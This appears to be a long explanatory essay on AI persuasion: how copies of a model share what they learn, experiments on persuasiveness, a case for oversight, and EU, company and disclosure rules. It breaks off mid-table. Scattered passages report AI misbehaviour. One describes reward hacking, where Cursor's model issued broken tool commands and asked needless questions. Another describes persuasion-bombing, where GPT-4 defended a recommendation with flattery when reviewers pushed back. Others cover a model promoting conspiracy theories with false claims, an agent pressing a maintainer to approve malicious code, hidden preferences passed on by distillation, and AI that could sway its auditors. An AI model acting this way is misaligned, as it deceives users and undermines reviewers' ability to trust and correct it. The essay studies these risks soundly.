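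Hinton developed the argument in a June 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post). Two copies of a model can read different parts of the internet. What one copy reads might lead it to raise the strength (weight) of a connection from 2.4 to 2.5. If the copies keep averaging their weights, each learns from what the other has read.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. They have to put what they know into sentences. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and that people exchange 10 bits a second at best.

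His estimates of the resulting advantage vary widely and are illustrations, not measurements, of a very large gap. In the interview he said that AI systems share information "billions of times" better than people. The abstract of his lecture that month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the figure as "millions of times". Dividing his own figure of trillions of bits a second by 10 gives an advantage of at least 100 billion times.

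Writers on digital minds made similar arguments before modern language models existed. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Sotala pointed out that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Sotala also suggested that if skills come in self-contained modules, one mind could master a skill and share it with all the others. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

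Sotala expected the advantage to shrink if digital minds turned out to be hard to understand and modify. Bostrom noted that direct memory transfer needs a standard format, so it wouldn't work between every pair of AI systems. Both conditions matter for language models. Copying a whole model is easy, but its skills are spread through its weights, and nobody can take one skill out of a GPT model and insert it into a Llama model. The nearest equivalent to Sotala's modules is an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights, and it generally fits only the model it was made for.

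### What 160 billion sentences means

Hinton's figure for a sentence allows a rough calculation. Take a model with one trillion parameters that uses 16 bits to store each one:

*1 trillion parameters × 16 bits = 16 trillion bits*

*16 trillion bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 160 billion sentences*

A person communicating at 10 bits a second would need about 51,000 years to pass on 16 trillion bits. A network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would take about 27 minutes.

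The figure of 16 trillion bits is the size of the file, not a measure of what the model has learned. The file is just as large before training, when the weights are random numbers and contain no knowledge. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 would double the file without adding any knowledge.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training small ones on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with an earlier estimate to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

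For a model with a trillion parameters, that range would mean 20 to 40 billion sentences' worth of facts, an eighth to a quarter of the figure based on file size. This is a large extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

Even a perfect measure of capacity wouldn't show how much new information one copy of a model can give another, because the two already have nearly everything in common. If one copy learns a single fact and the developer passes it on by replacing all of the other's weights, the developer transfers 16 trillion bits to convey perhaps 100 bits of new information, which would fit in a sentence.

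### How transfer happens in practice

Developers have four main ways to pass knowledge between AI systems.

| Method | What passes | New release needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Everything the model has learned | Yes |
| Combining updates during training | Changes that different data suggest | Yes |
| Distillation | Behaviour that shows in a model's output | Yes |
| Sharing prompts, tools or memory | Instructions, programs and notes | No |

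A company copies weights whenever it runs one model on many servers. Weights can also pass between companies. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about as many as the model in the calculation above, and Cursor didn't have to train them from scratch.

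Combining updates is the process Hinton describes. Developers divide the training data among many copies, work out how each copy's share would change the weights, and apply the average to all of them:

*new weight = old weight + average of the changes the copies suggest*

In Hinton's example, if the second copy's reading suggested no change, both copies would move from 2.4 to the average, 2.45. Averaging works because the copies start out identical. In two networks trained separately, the numbers at the same position in the file do different jobs, so their average is usually useless.

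This updating normally stops when a developer releases the model, although the developer can still copy the finished weights to more servers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a released model's weights are frozen, and that what looks like memory is a separate database of notes about earlier chats. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes deployed language models as "mostly static artifacts". So by default, a chatbot that finds a persuasive argument in one conversation doesn't pass it to the other copies running at that moment. Hinton's description fits models in training much better than it fits chatbots talking with the public.

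Some companies can now update a model within hours. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in March 2026 Cursor described a system that turns programmers' reactions to its coding assistant into rewards, retrains the model on them, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor had earlier reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its model for suggesting code, and collect data for the next step. Copies of a model still don't learn from each other during conversations, but each new version learns from all of them.

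In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which Hinton co-wrote, describes training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. For a handwritten 2, the teacher might assign a small probability to 3 and a smaller one to 7, so the student also learns which digits look alike. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton wrote that distillation is less effective than sharing weights, but that it works between networks with different structures. Distillation therefore avoids Bostrom's problem of formats.

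Outsiders can also distill a model without seeing its weights, by collecting its replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. The campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and Anthropic doesn't mention persuasion among their aims.

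Shared prompts, tools and memory can pass on knowledge without any change to the weights. A developer who edits the standing instructions changes how every copy behaves from the next conversation. According to Arize's *What Is Continual Learning?*, a team can ship a prompt change in an afternoon and reverse it in minutes, while new weights require computing power and a full re-evaluation. Prompts can also hold lessons from experience. *Learning, Fast and Slow* reports a method that stores task-specific lessons in a model's prompt while changing its weights slowly. On reasoning tasks, the method was up to three times as sample-efficient as changing the weights alone.

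A memory that every copy of an AI system could read would come close to Bostrom's synchronised databases. But chat memories usually belong to one user, and pooling them would risk exposing private conversations. A stored memory also helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment, whereas what a model learns in training is always present in its weights.

### Passing on the ability to persuade

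Research on political persuasion already contains two examples of transfer. In the simpler one, Hackenburg and colleagues took the fact-giving strategy from earlier research and put it into the prompts of six models from four companies. None of the models needed retraining.

This lesson fits into a few sentences, so sharing it does not require the trillions of bits in Hinton's argument. The AI systems could apply it immediately and in full. The elite debaters could read the same prompt during their coaching, but improved by only 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

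The other example is the reward model that picked replies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. It was a version of GPT-4o trained on GPT-4o's own conversations with the public. There were more than five times as many of these as the typical canvasser in the expert comparison had ever held. The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to 9 percentage points, even though Llama came from a different company and had taken part in none of those conversations.

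The same research shows that persuasive skill doesn't transfer automatically. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment, which is close to ordinary distillation, didn't make them significantly more persuasive. One possible reason is that it's hard to tell from a successful conversation why it succeeded. Many of the people in those dialogues may have been unusually easy to persuade, in which case the models were copying ordinary conversations.

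Cursor improves its coding assistant by learning from real users, because a person is harder to simulate than a computer. A company could try to improve a deployed persuasive chatbot the same way, but it would need to know which conversations had worked. Cursor can see whether a programmer keeps the code, and a shop or charity can see at once whether someone paid, but a political campaign rarely finds out how the people its chatbot talked to voted. Rapid learning from live conversations therefore seems more likely in sales and fundraising than in politics.

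The difference between AI systems and human persuaders is also smaller than Hinton's comparison of two people talking suggests. A fundraising firm can email a new script to all its canvassers at once, and a book can teach a million readers. But people can't share practice, so each canvasser has to learn separately how to use the script. A new recruit starts from the beginning, whereas a new copy of a model has all the skill of the old one from its first conversation.

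### Shared errors and shared corrections

The mechanisms that spread useful lessons between AI systems also spread bad ones. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's account, live feedback improved the coding assistant on several measures, including a 2.28% increase in how often its edits persisted. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool commands, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. A sales chatbot trained on purchases could similarly learn to leave out the fees because customers then buy more, and the next update would spread that habit to its conversations with every customer.

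A common slant matters more than the same slant in one person, because the slants of many separate people partly cancel out. For a group of *n* persuaders, the typical size of the group's overall slant is:

*group slant = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)*

Here *s* is the typical slant of one persuader, and ρ measures how closely different persuaders' slants agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Suppose there are 10,000 persuaders and *s* is 5 points. The group's slant is typically 0.05 points if their slants are unrelated, but 5 points if the persuaders are identical copies. Real people fall in between, since canvassers for one party read the same briefings. A ρ of 0.1 is enough to give a group slant of 1.6 points. Copies of a model can also differ a little, because the businesses that use them write different prompts.

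Distillation can also pass on a slant that nobody can see in the training data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal, actor or politician and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any malformed sequences and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% when the teacher had no such instruction.

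The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the European model Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Each student also started from the same base model as its teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about distillation between different companies' models. Naming a favourite politician is also different from arguing for one. But the result means that reading the training data can't guarantee that a student is free of its teacher's preferences. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the number sequences of a teacher that preferred pandas from neutral ones did barely better than chance.

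Corrections can spread as widely as errors. If 10,000 canvassers have been repeating a false statistic, their employer has to reach each of them and hope they change what they say. With an AI system, a developer can add one line to a prompt and reach every copy that uses it.

Making a correction is often harder than distributing it. Arize warns that prompt edits can fix one case while breaking two others. Faults in the weights are harder still to correct. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. The developer can return to an earlier version if it kept one and knows when the fault appeared, but it loses everything useful the model has learned since.

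Developers also can't correct weights that other people have downloaded unless those people choose to install the correction. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton calls it "crazy" to release the weights of large models, because anyone can then train them further for harmful purposes. Similarly, correcting Claude wouldn't change a distilled model that had already learned from its replies, and Anthropic expects such models to lack the original's safeguards. Faults could pass through several companies this way. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Moonshot used its exchanges with Claude to train Kimi K2.5, but if it did, some of Claude's habits may have reached Cursor's Composer as well.

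Downloaded weights have one advantage for their users. If a developer or an intruder slants a model, everyone who uses the hosted version gets the slant with the next update, probably without noticing. Someone running an older copy on their own computer keeps its existing faults but doesn't get the new one.

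## The argument for overseeing deployment, premise by premise

A careless canvasser misleads the people on one street, but a fault in a popular model can reach everyone who talks with it. Differences of this kind are the basis of an argument for overseeing persuasive AI:

1. In text conversation, AI systems change minds at least as well as skilled people do.
2. They can do so at any hour and with many people at once.
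3. Developers can give what one system learns to all the others.
4. The limits on human persuaders, such as cost, fatigue, conscience and variety of views, bind AI systems less.
5. Audiences cannot reliably screen out false claims.

Therefore, those who build and deploy such systems need oversight.

Hackenburg and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that if audiences can't screen out falsehoods, accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy the AI. The five premises are factual, so a conclusion about what people ought to do also requires a principle. One candidate is that anyone who can influence many people in ways they can't check should answer to somebody else. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that oversight would do more good than harm. Several objections concern one of these unstated steps rather than the evidence.

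### How well the evidence supports the premises

The evidence for premise 1 is strong within narrow limits. The AI was more persuasive than every group of experts in typed conversations about policy. Among people who had opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the human groups. But the participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so the premise doesn't cover speech or arguments between friends.

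The argument might hold even if AI systems are not this skilled. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, argues that personal interaction time is the scarce resource in persuasion, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than brief contacts do. If so, an AI of ordinary skill could have a large effect on people who spent enough time with it.

Premise 2 is true of capacity, since a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, but it doesn't show that anyone wants to talk with them. Premise 3 holds for copies of one model, though normally only after an update, and it holds less reliably between companies. The UK AI Security Institute takes the possibility seriously. Its policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with their effect on the person being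 persuaded could help someone train a persuasive model.

Premise 4 combines four claims, and the one about fatigue is the weakest. Hackenburg and colleagues tested for fatigue and found that human persuaders were no less effective in later conversations than in earlier ones. The platform opened for only four hours a day, so canvassers may still tire over a full shift. An AI conversation costs far less than one with a canvasser at £140 an hour, but a campaign still has to pay to find someone willing to talk.

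The claim about conscience has better support. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 390 people write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them. Higher reported numbers earned more money. When told to cheat outright, about half of the human agents refused, even though they had a financial incentive to comply. GPT-4 and three other models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it.

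A die roll worth a few cents is very different from a lie to a voter, and all four models are old. Newer models vary. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, but Claude Opus 4.6 promoted them with many false claims. It did so even though *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, bars businesses from instructing Claude to deceive users with false information. An employer who wants a hundred canvassers to lie has to get each of them to agree, whereas an AI developer's training largely determines whether every copy of a model will comply.

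Köbis and colleagues also found that people behave less honestly when they can give a machine a goal instead of an explicit order. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set the machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The rest did not all want wholesale cheating, since some chose a setting in between. Telling an AI to be as persuasive as possible resembles turning that dial. A campaign can do so without asking for falsehoods, but in the large British experiments, the changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

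On variety of views, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an "outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. This follows from the number of users and isn't evidence that opinions have converged. Competition between companies preserves some variety, provided their models don't share the same slant.

Premise 5 has moderate support, because people in the expert comparison seemed poor at noticing false claims but gave only one overall rating. The finding also applies to human persuaders, so premise 5 alone would justify checking campaign leaflets as much as chatbots.

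The table shows what remains of the argument if one premise turns out to be false.

| False premise | What would still follow |
|---|---|
| 1. Skill | AI could still have influence through sheer volume, so the largest deployments would need the most attention |
| 2. Scale | An AI would be one more skilled advocate, and the rules for human campaigners might be enough |
| 3. Shared learning | Lessons and faults would stay in one system, and overseers would have to check each system separately |
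| 4. Weaker limits | Budgets and refusals would restrain AI campaigns much as they restrain human ones |
| 5. Poor screening | Audiences could deal with false claims themselves, but hidden aims and one-sided selections of true facts would remain |

The case for oversight depends most on premises 2 and 4, because they supply most of the reason to treat AI persuaders differently from human ones. It depends less on premise 1, even though that premise gets the most press coverage.

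### Objections to the conclusion

Even a very good persuader achieves little if nobody replies. Tappin (2025), one of Hackenburg's co-authors, points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message twice as persuasive as average that reaches 1,000 people has a fiftieth of the total effect of an average message that reaches 100,000.

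The need for an audience limits campaigns much more than it limits the assistants that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". His warning isn't evidence that any company has done so. User numbers also overstate exposure to persuasion, because some requests, such as asking for a recipe, don't involve any. Oversight is therefore still needed, but the exposure objection changes which systems need it most.

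Other critics say that persuasion is lawful speech and often useful. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* calls mass persuasion a legitimate means of social progress, and argues that a chatbot that wins voters over with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments isn't obviously harmful. Simon suggests that public bodies could use persuasive AI to help people quit smoking. These are good reasons to reject any rule about which lawful opinions an AI may defend. They are much weaker reasons to reject testing a system or requiring it to declare its aim, since the speaker can still make the same case, just as companies can still advertise even though regulators penalise false advertising.

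Tappin also notes that political adverts are typically full of spin and cherry-picking, so a chatbot that sometimes misleads people may still be better than what it replaces. How beneficial a chatbot looks can depend on what it is compared with. In one experiment that Tappin describes, people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with GPT-3, and about equally so after the same time with an anonymous stranger, but not after 15 minutes of YouTube. The EU's AI Act raises the same problem because it bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to harmful decisions they would not "otherwise" have taken, but does not specify the alternative.

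Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the comparison matters, and found that some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. But an AI can be more accurate and still spread more falsehoods, because it makes many more claims. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims and a fifth are false, while a debater makes five and two are false. The AI's listener hears about seven falsehoods instead of two, but also about 30 truths instead of three. It isn't obvious which listener ends up better informed, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. It makes sense to judge AI persuasion against real campaigns rather than a standard that no campaign meets, but that comparison requires someone to measure how accurate the systems are.

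Cheap chatbots could also help people who can't afford expensive advocacy. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 US election cycle, according to Bailey and Torres, who think low-cost chatbots could reduce the disadvantage of poorer campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues see similar opportunities for small charities and grassroots activists. Cheap tools also help scam gangs. Oversight that came with heavy paperwork could take the benefit away from small charities, which can't afford the lawyers that large companies can. That is a serious objection to putting the same duties on every user, but a much weaker one to putting them on a few large developers.

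### Two routes to concentrated influence

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence instead of spreading it. One is that users who can afford the best systems could deploy them widely. Large companies, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influencing people. Because the AI beat professionals as well as amateurs, these organizations could use it to replace the persuaders they employ in text campaigns, not just to assist them. They might then prevail over rivals who have stronger arguments.

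*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* raises a similar concern about powerful actors with privileged access to post-training that makes models more persuasive. But similar techniques work on small, freely available models, so a lasting technical monopoly seems unlikely. Rich campaigns' main advantage will probably still be that they can pay for an audience.

The other route is through the suppliers, and giving every user equal access doesn't close it. Suppose two campaigns rent the same model at the same price, but it produces forceful arguments for one side and adds caveats to arguments for the other. The company that trained the model has then given one campaign an advantage, even though both have the same access. Suppliers already make decisions of this kind. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories presumably reflects one, and most people would welcome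 it. A supplier could also make a model favour one side of a debate about the pension age, and users who see only their own conversations would struggle to notice.

Commercial pressure offers some protection, because a company that openly took sides would risk losing customers on the other side. It offers much less against a slant that customers can't see. The companies that supply AI systems are therefore a stronger reason for oversight than the campaigns that use them. Rival campaigns have an incentive to expose each other, but they may both depend on the same few suppliers.

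Cheaper persuasion might also lead powerful people to want a more divided public. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents an economic model in which an elite can pay to shift public support before a majority vote, but doesn't know which policy it will prefer in future. A divided public suits such an elite because changing a few minds can then change the majority. If 51 of 100 voters support a policy, the elite has to change two minds to create a majority against it, but if 90 support it, the elite has to change 41. In the model, an elite that intervenes therefore tends to push society towards polarisation, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

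That prediction depends on opinions staying roughly where the elite puts them. Since most of the AI's effect fades within months, an elite might do better to persuade people just before each vote. A rival elite would also complicate the prediction, since each side would want a majority too large for the other to overturn.

The power of suppliers also leads to probably the hardest objection to oversight, which is that an overseer who decides what a persuasive AI may say gains influence over public opinion. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that fears about AI persuasion probably outstrip reality, but they worry that states which control AI development could build their preferred narratives into AI systems. Under such a government, an overseer could be more dangerous than the company it oversees.

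Without an overseer, the companies hold the power by default, so the problem remains. Limiting overseers to questions that don't require them to take a side would partly solve it. They could check, for example, whether an AI declares its aim and whether it argues equally well for opposing positions. Checking accuracy is riskier, because someone has to rule on disputed facts. The argument therefore supports narrow powers much better than a general authority over what AI systems may argue.

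### When the persuadee is the supervisor

Oversight often relies on people to check an AI's work, and the AI could persuade them too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with misaligned objectives (goals its developers didn't intend) could influence the people who audit it. If auditors are as easy to persuade as other people and no better at spotting false claims, the evidence used to argue for oversight also suggests that human review is less dependable.

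In research on how people use AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A reviewer who rejects everything avoids over-reliance but is useless, so a good reviewer needs to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect.

People's ability to do this varies with the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence questions, the kind for which human judgement is most needed. The AI got 76 wrong. Seeing its top answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but didn't meaningfully help on the others, where people usually adopted its wrong answers. Some would probably have made the same mistakes unaided. The researchers didn't find this pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing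 the AI's answers.

Legal reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They used an AI to help check requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other party doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The reviewers followed some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them. They gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by over-relying on it, and on most of the legal requirements they did better with the AI than it did alone. One likely reason is that they could check its advice against the documents, whereas someone answering a hard question may have nothing to check the AI's answer against.

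In both of these experiments, the AI gave advice without pressing people to take it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of something closer to persuasion. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it added apologies and flattery but kept its original conclusion. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

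That goes too far for a study of one task and one model from 2023. Classifying GPT-4's replies doesn't show how often the consultants gave in. The education writer Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and points out that defending an answer is a normal response to a request to validate it. Even so, the study identifies a real weakness in checking an AI's work by asking the AI about it, because the reviewer may receive a better argument for the same mistake.

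An AI may also put pressure on people outside the organisation that runs it. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, an agent pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, August 2026).

Reviewers have advantages over the people being persuaded in most experiments. They can take their time, consult colleagues and look at the work without discussing it with the system that produced it. But even a low error rate can let through many mistakes when an AI produces a lot of work. A reviewer who wrongly approves one faulty item in 100 will approve about 100 in 10,000, or about 200 if persuasion raises that rate to two in 100.

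## Which forms of oversight fit the evidence

An AI may also persuade the people who review its work, so oversight can't rest on human review alone. Other measures include testing systems before release and limiting how long people chat with them. Governments and companies adopted many of these measures before anyone had compared AI systems with expert persuaders, and some of the rules target features that turned out to matter little.

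### Testing before release

Developers can measure how well a new model persuades or manipulates people, and hold it back or add safeguards if the result is too high. The largest companies disagree on whether these measurements belong among their main safety tests.

Under its original Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, so a high rating for persuasion could have stopped a release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead handles persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and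 investigations of misuse.

Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement which of these tests persuasion fails. Persuasion is clearly measurable, and it is most likely to fail the last test, since most of a shift in opinion fades within months. But some of the consequences are permanent, because a voter can't take back a vote and a scam victim rarely recovers the money. The measures that replaced tracking may restrain users and shape the model's behaviour, but none of them requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a new model is.

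By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. This is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google must then judge its safeguards adequate before releasing the model to the public. The company calls the level exploratory and may change it.

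Akbulut and colleagues describe nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards. Afterwards they made choices that included committing money. The researchers measured both how many manipulative tactics the model used and what resulted, and found that using more tactics didn't consistently make the model more successful. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that success in one subject area didn't predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health.

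A program that counts manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for a trial with people. Gausen argues that this is true of automated tests in general, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was more effective than material produced without AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models, and that it did not reach the company's alert threshold. This is compatible with the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which the same model successfully promoted conspiracy theories using mostly false claims. Google's threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, so a model can stay below it and still deceive people when told to. Comparing each model with the previous one can also miss slow growth, since five successive gains of 1 percentage point might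 each be too small to detect.

The timing of the tests is also a weakness. Google runs a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities. To spot those capabilities, it looks at features such as a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. But as the two versions of GPT-4o showed, new post-training could make a model much more persuasive without making it larger. So it would be better to repeat the persuasion test after every major round of post-training.

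Such tests are fairly cheap. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two models at the usual significance level, each model needs about this many participants:

*people per model = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

If individual results vary by 20 points and the difference that matters is 2 points, a study needs 1,600 people per model. Paying the 3,200 people needed to compare two models £12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost £12,800, before platform fees and staff. Nine such studies would cost about £115,000. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford this, but a charity that rents one can't, which is a good reason to place the duty on developers.

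Testing whether a model will try to persuade is easier than testing whether it succeeds, because it doesn't require measuring whether people change their minds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models nearly always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, and tried less often on plainly harmful subjects. In the later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A refusal protects people however persuasive the model would have been, so a sensible programme would measure both how often models try to persuade and how often they succeed.

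Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood. That reason is much weaker now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. For persuasion, the company relies heavily on how it trains Claude to behave, including the rule in Claude's constitution against deceiving users.

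In Europe the companies have less freedom to choose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed, so OpenAI must still assess manipulation there, even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. But the code largely lets each company define how much risk is acceptable, and Meta refused to sign.

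### Banning manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator has to show that the system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also have led people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and have caused, or been reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

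The evidence on persuasion consists almost entirely of averages, which makes individual cases hard to prove. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 36.3% of investors chose the worse fund without advice, and 65.2% chose it after talking with a chatbot that promoted it. If the chatbot pushed nobody towards the better fund, the share of those investors who chose the worse fund because of the chatbot was:

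*(65.2 − 36.3) ÷ 65.2 = 44%*

So even when the average effect is very large, any one of these investors would more likely than not have made the same mistake alone. A transcript might strengthen an individual's case. A regulator could also rely on the effect across a group, because the law covers groups, and it covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened.

The law's threshold of "significant harm" is still hard to apply. Researchers can't ethically manipulate people into serious losses, so Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes that fall short of it. They also point out that many small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. It is hard to say what significant harm a person suffers by changing their vote, even if a lie caused the change. It is also unclear whether a one-sided selection of true facts counts as a manipulative technique.

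Article 5 therefore suits extreme cases, such as a companion app that drives a vulnerable user into debt, much better than it suits everyday political persuasion. Lowering the standard of harm would make cases easier to win but would also expose ordinary campaigners to prosecution for the exaggeration and emotional appeals that human politicians use all the time.

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

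Disclosure rules are popular because they cost almost nothing to follow and don't restrict what anyone may argue. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires developers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to say so when a customer clearly asks.

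There is little evidence that AI labels weaken persuasion. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive a message was, how accurate people thought it was, or whether they intended to share it. Of the people who saw an AI or human label, 94.6% believed it, so people ignoring the labels doesn't explain the result. The older studies in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* have mixed results. In one, people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

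Where labels reduce an AI's influence, they also reduce its beneficial influence. In the COVID-19 study by Ballot and colleagues, the chatbot corrected false beliefs less effectively among people who knew it was an AI. If Tomaino is right that people argue back less against an AI, a label could occasionally make persuasion easier.

The better argument for these rules is that people are entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes their minds. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions has more effect on persuasion. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a card that quoted them roughly halved the change in opinion. A rule based on that result would require a campaign's chatbot to say whom it works for and what it wants the user to do. The campaign would lose some influence, but only over people who would respond differently if they knew this.

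Any such rule depends on the AI disclosing. In *RealityTest* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models disclose that they are AIs when someone asks. They first collected 3,152 written and spoken responses from 784 people in 49 countries, who had to work out whether an imagined conversation partner was human. People asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In others they asked about the partner's life or suggested a video call, and 37% included no clear attempt to find out. Most of these responses would not trigger a duty like Utah's, which begins only when a customer clearly asks.

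The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models. Clear admissions ranged from 8% to 92% among the text models. For the six best performers, they also varied the instructions:

| Instructions to the model | Clear admissions, range across six models |
|---|---|
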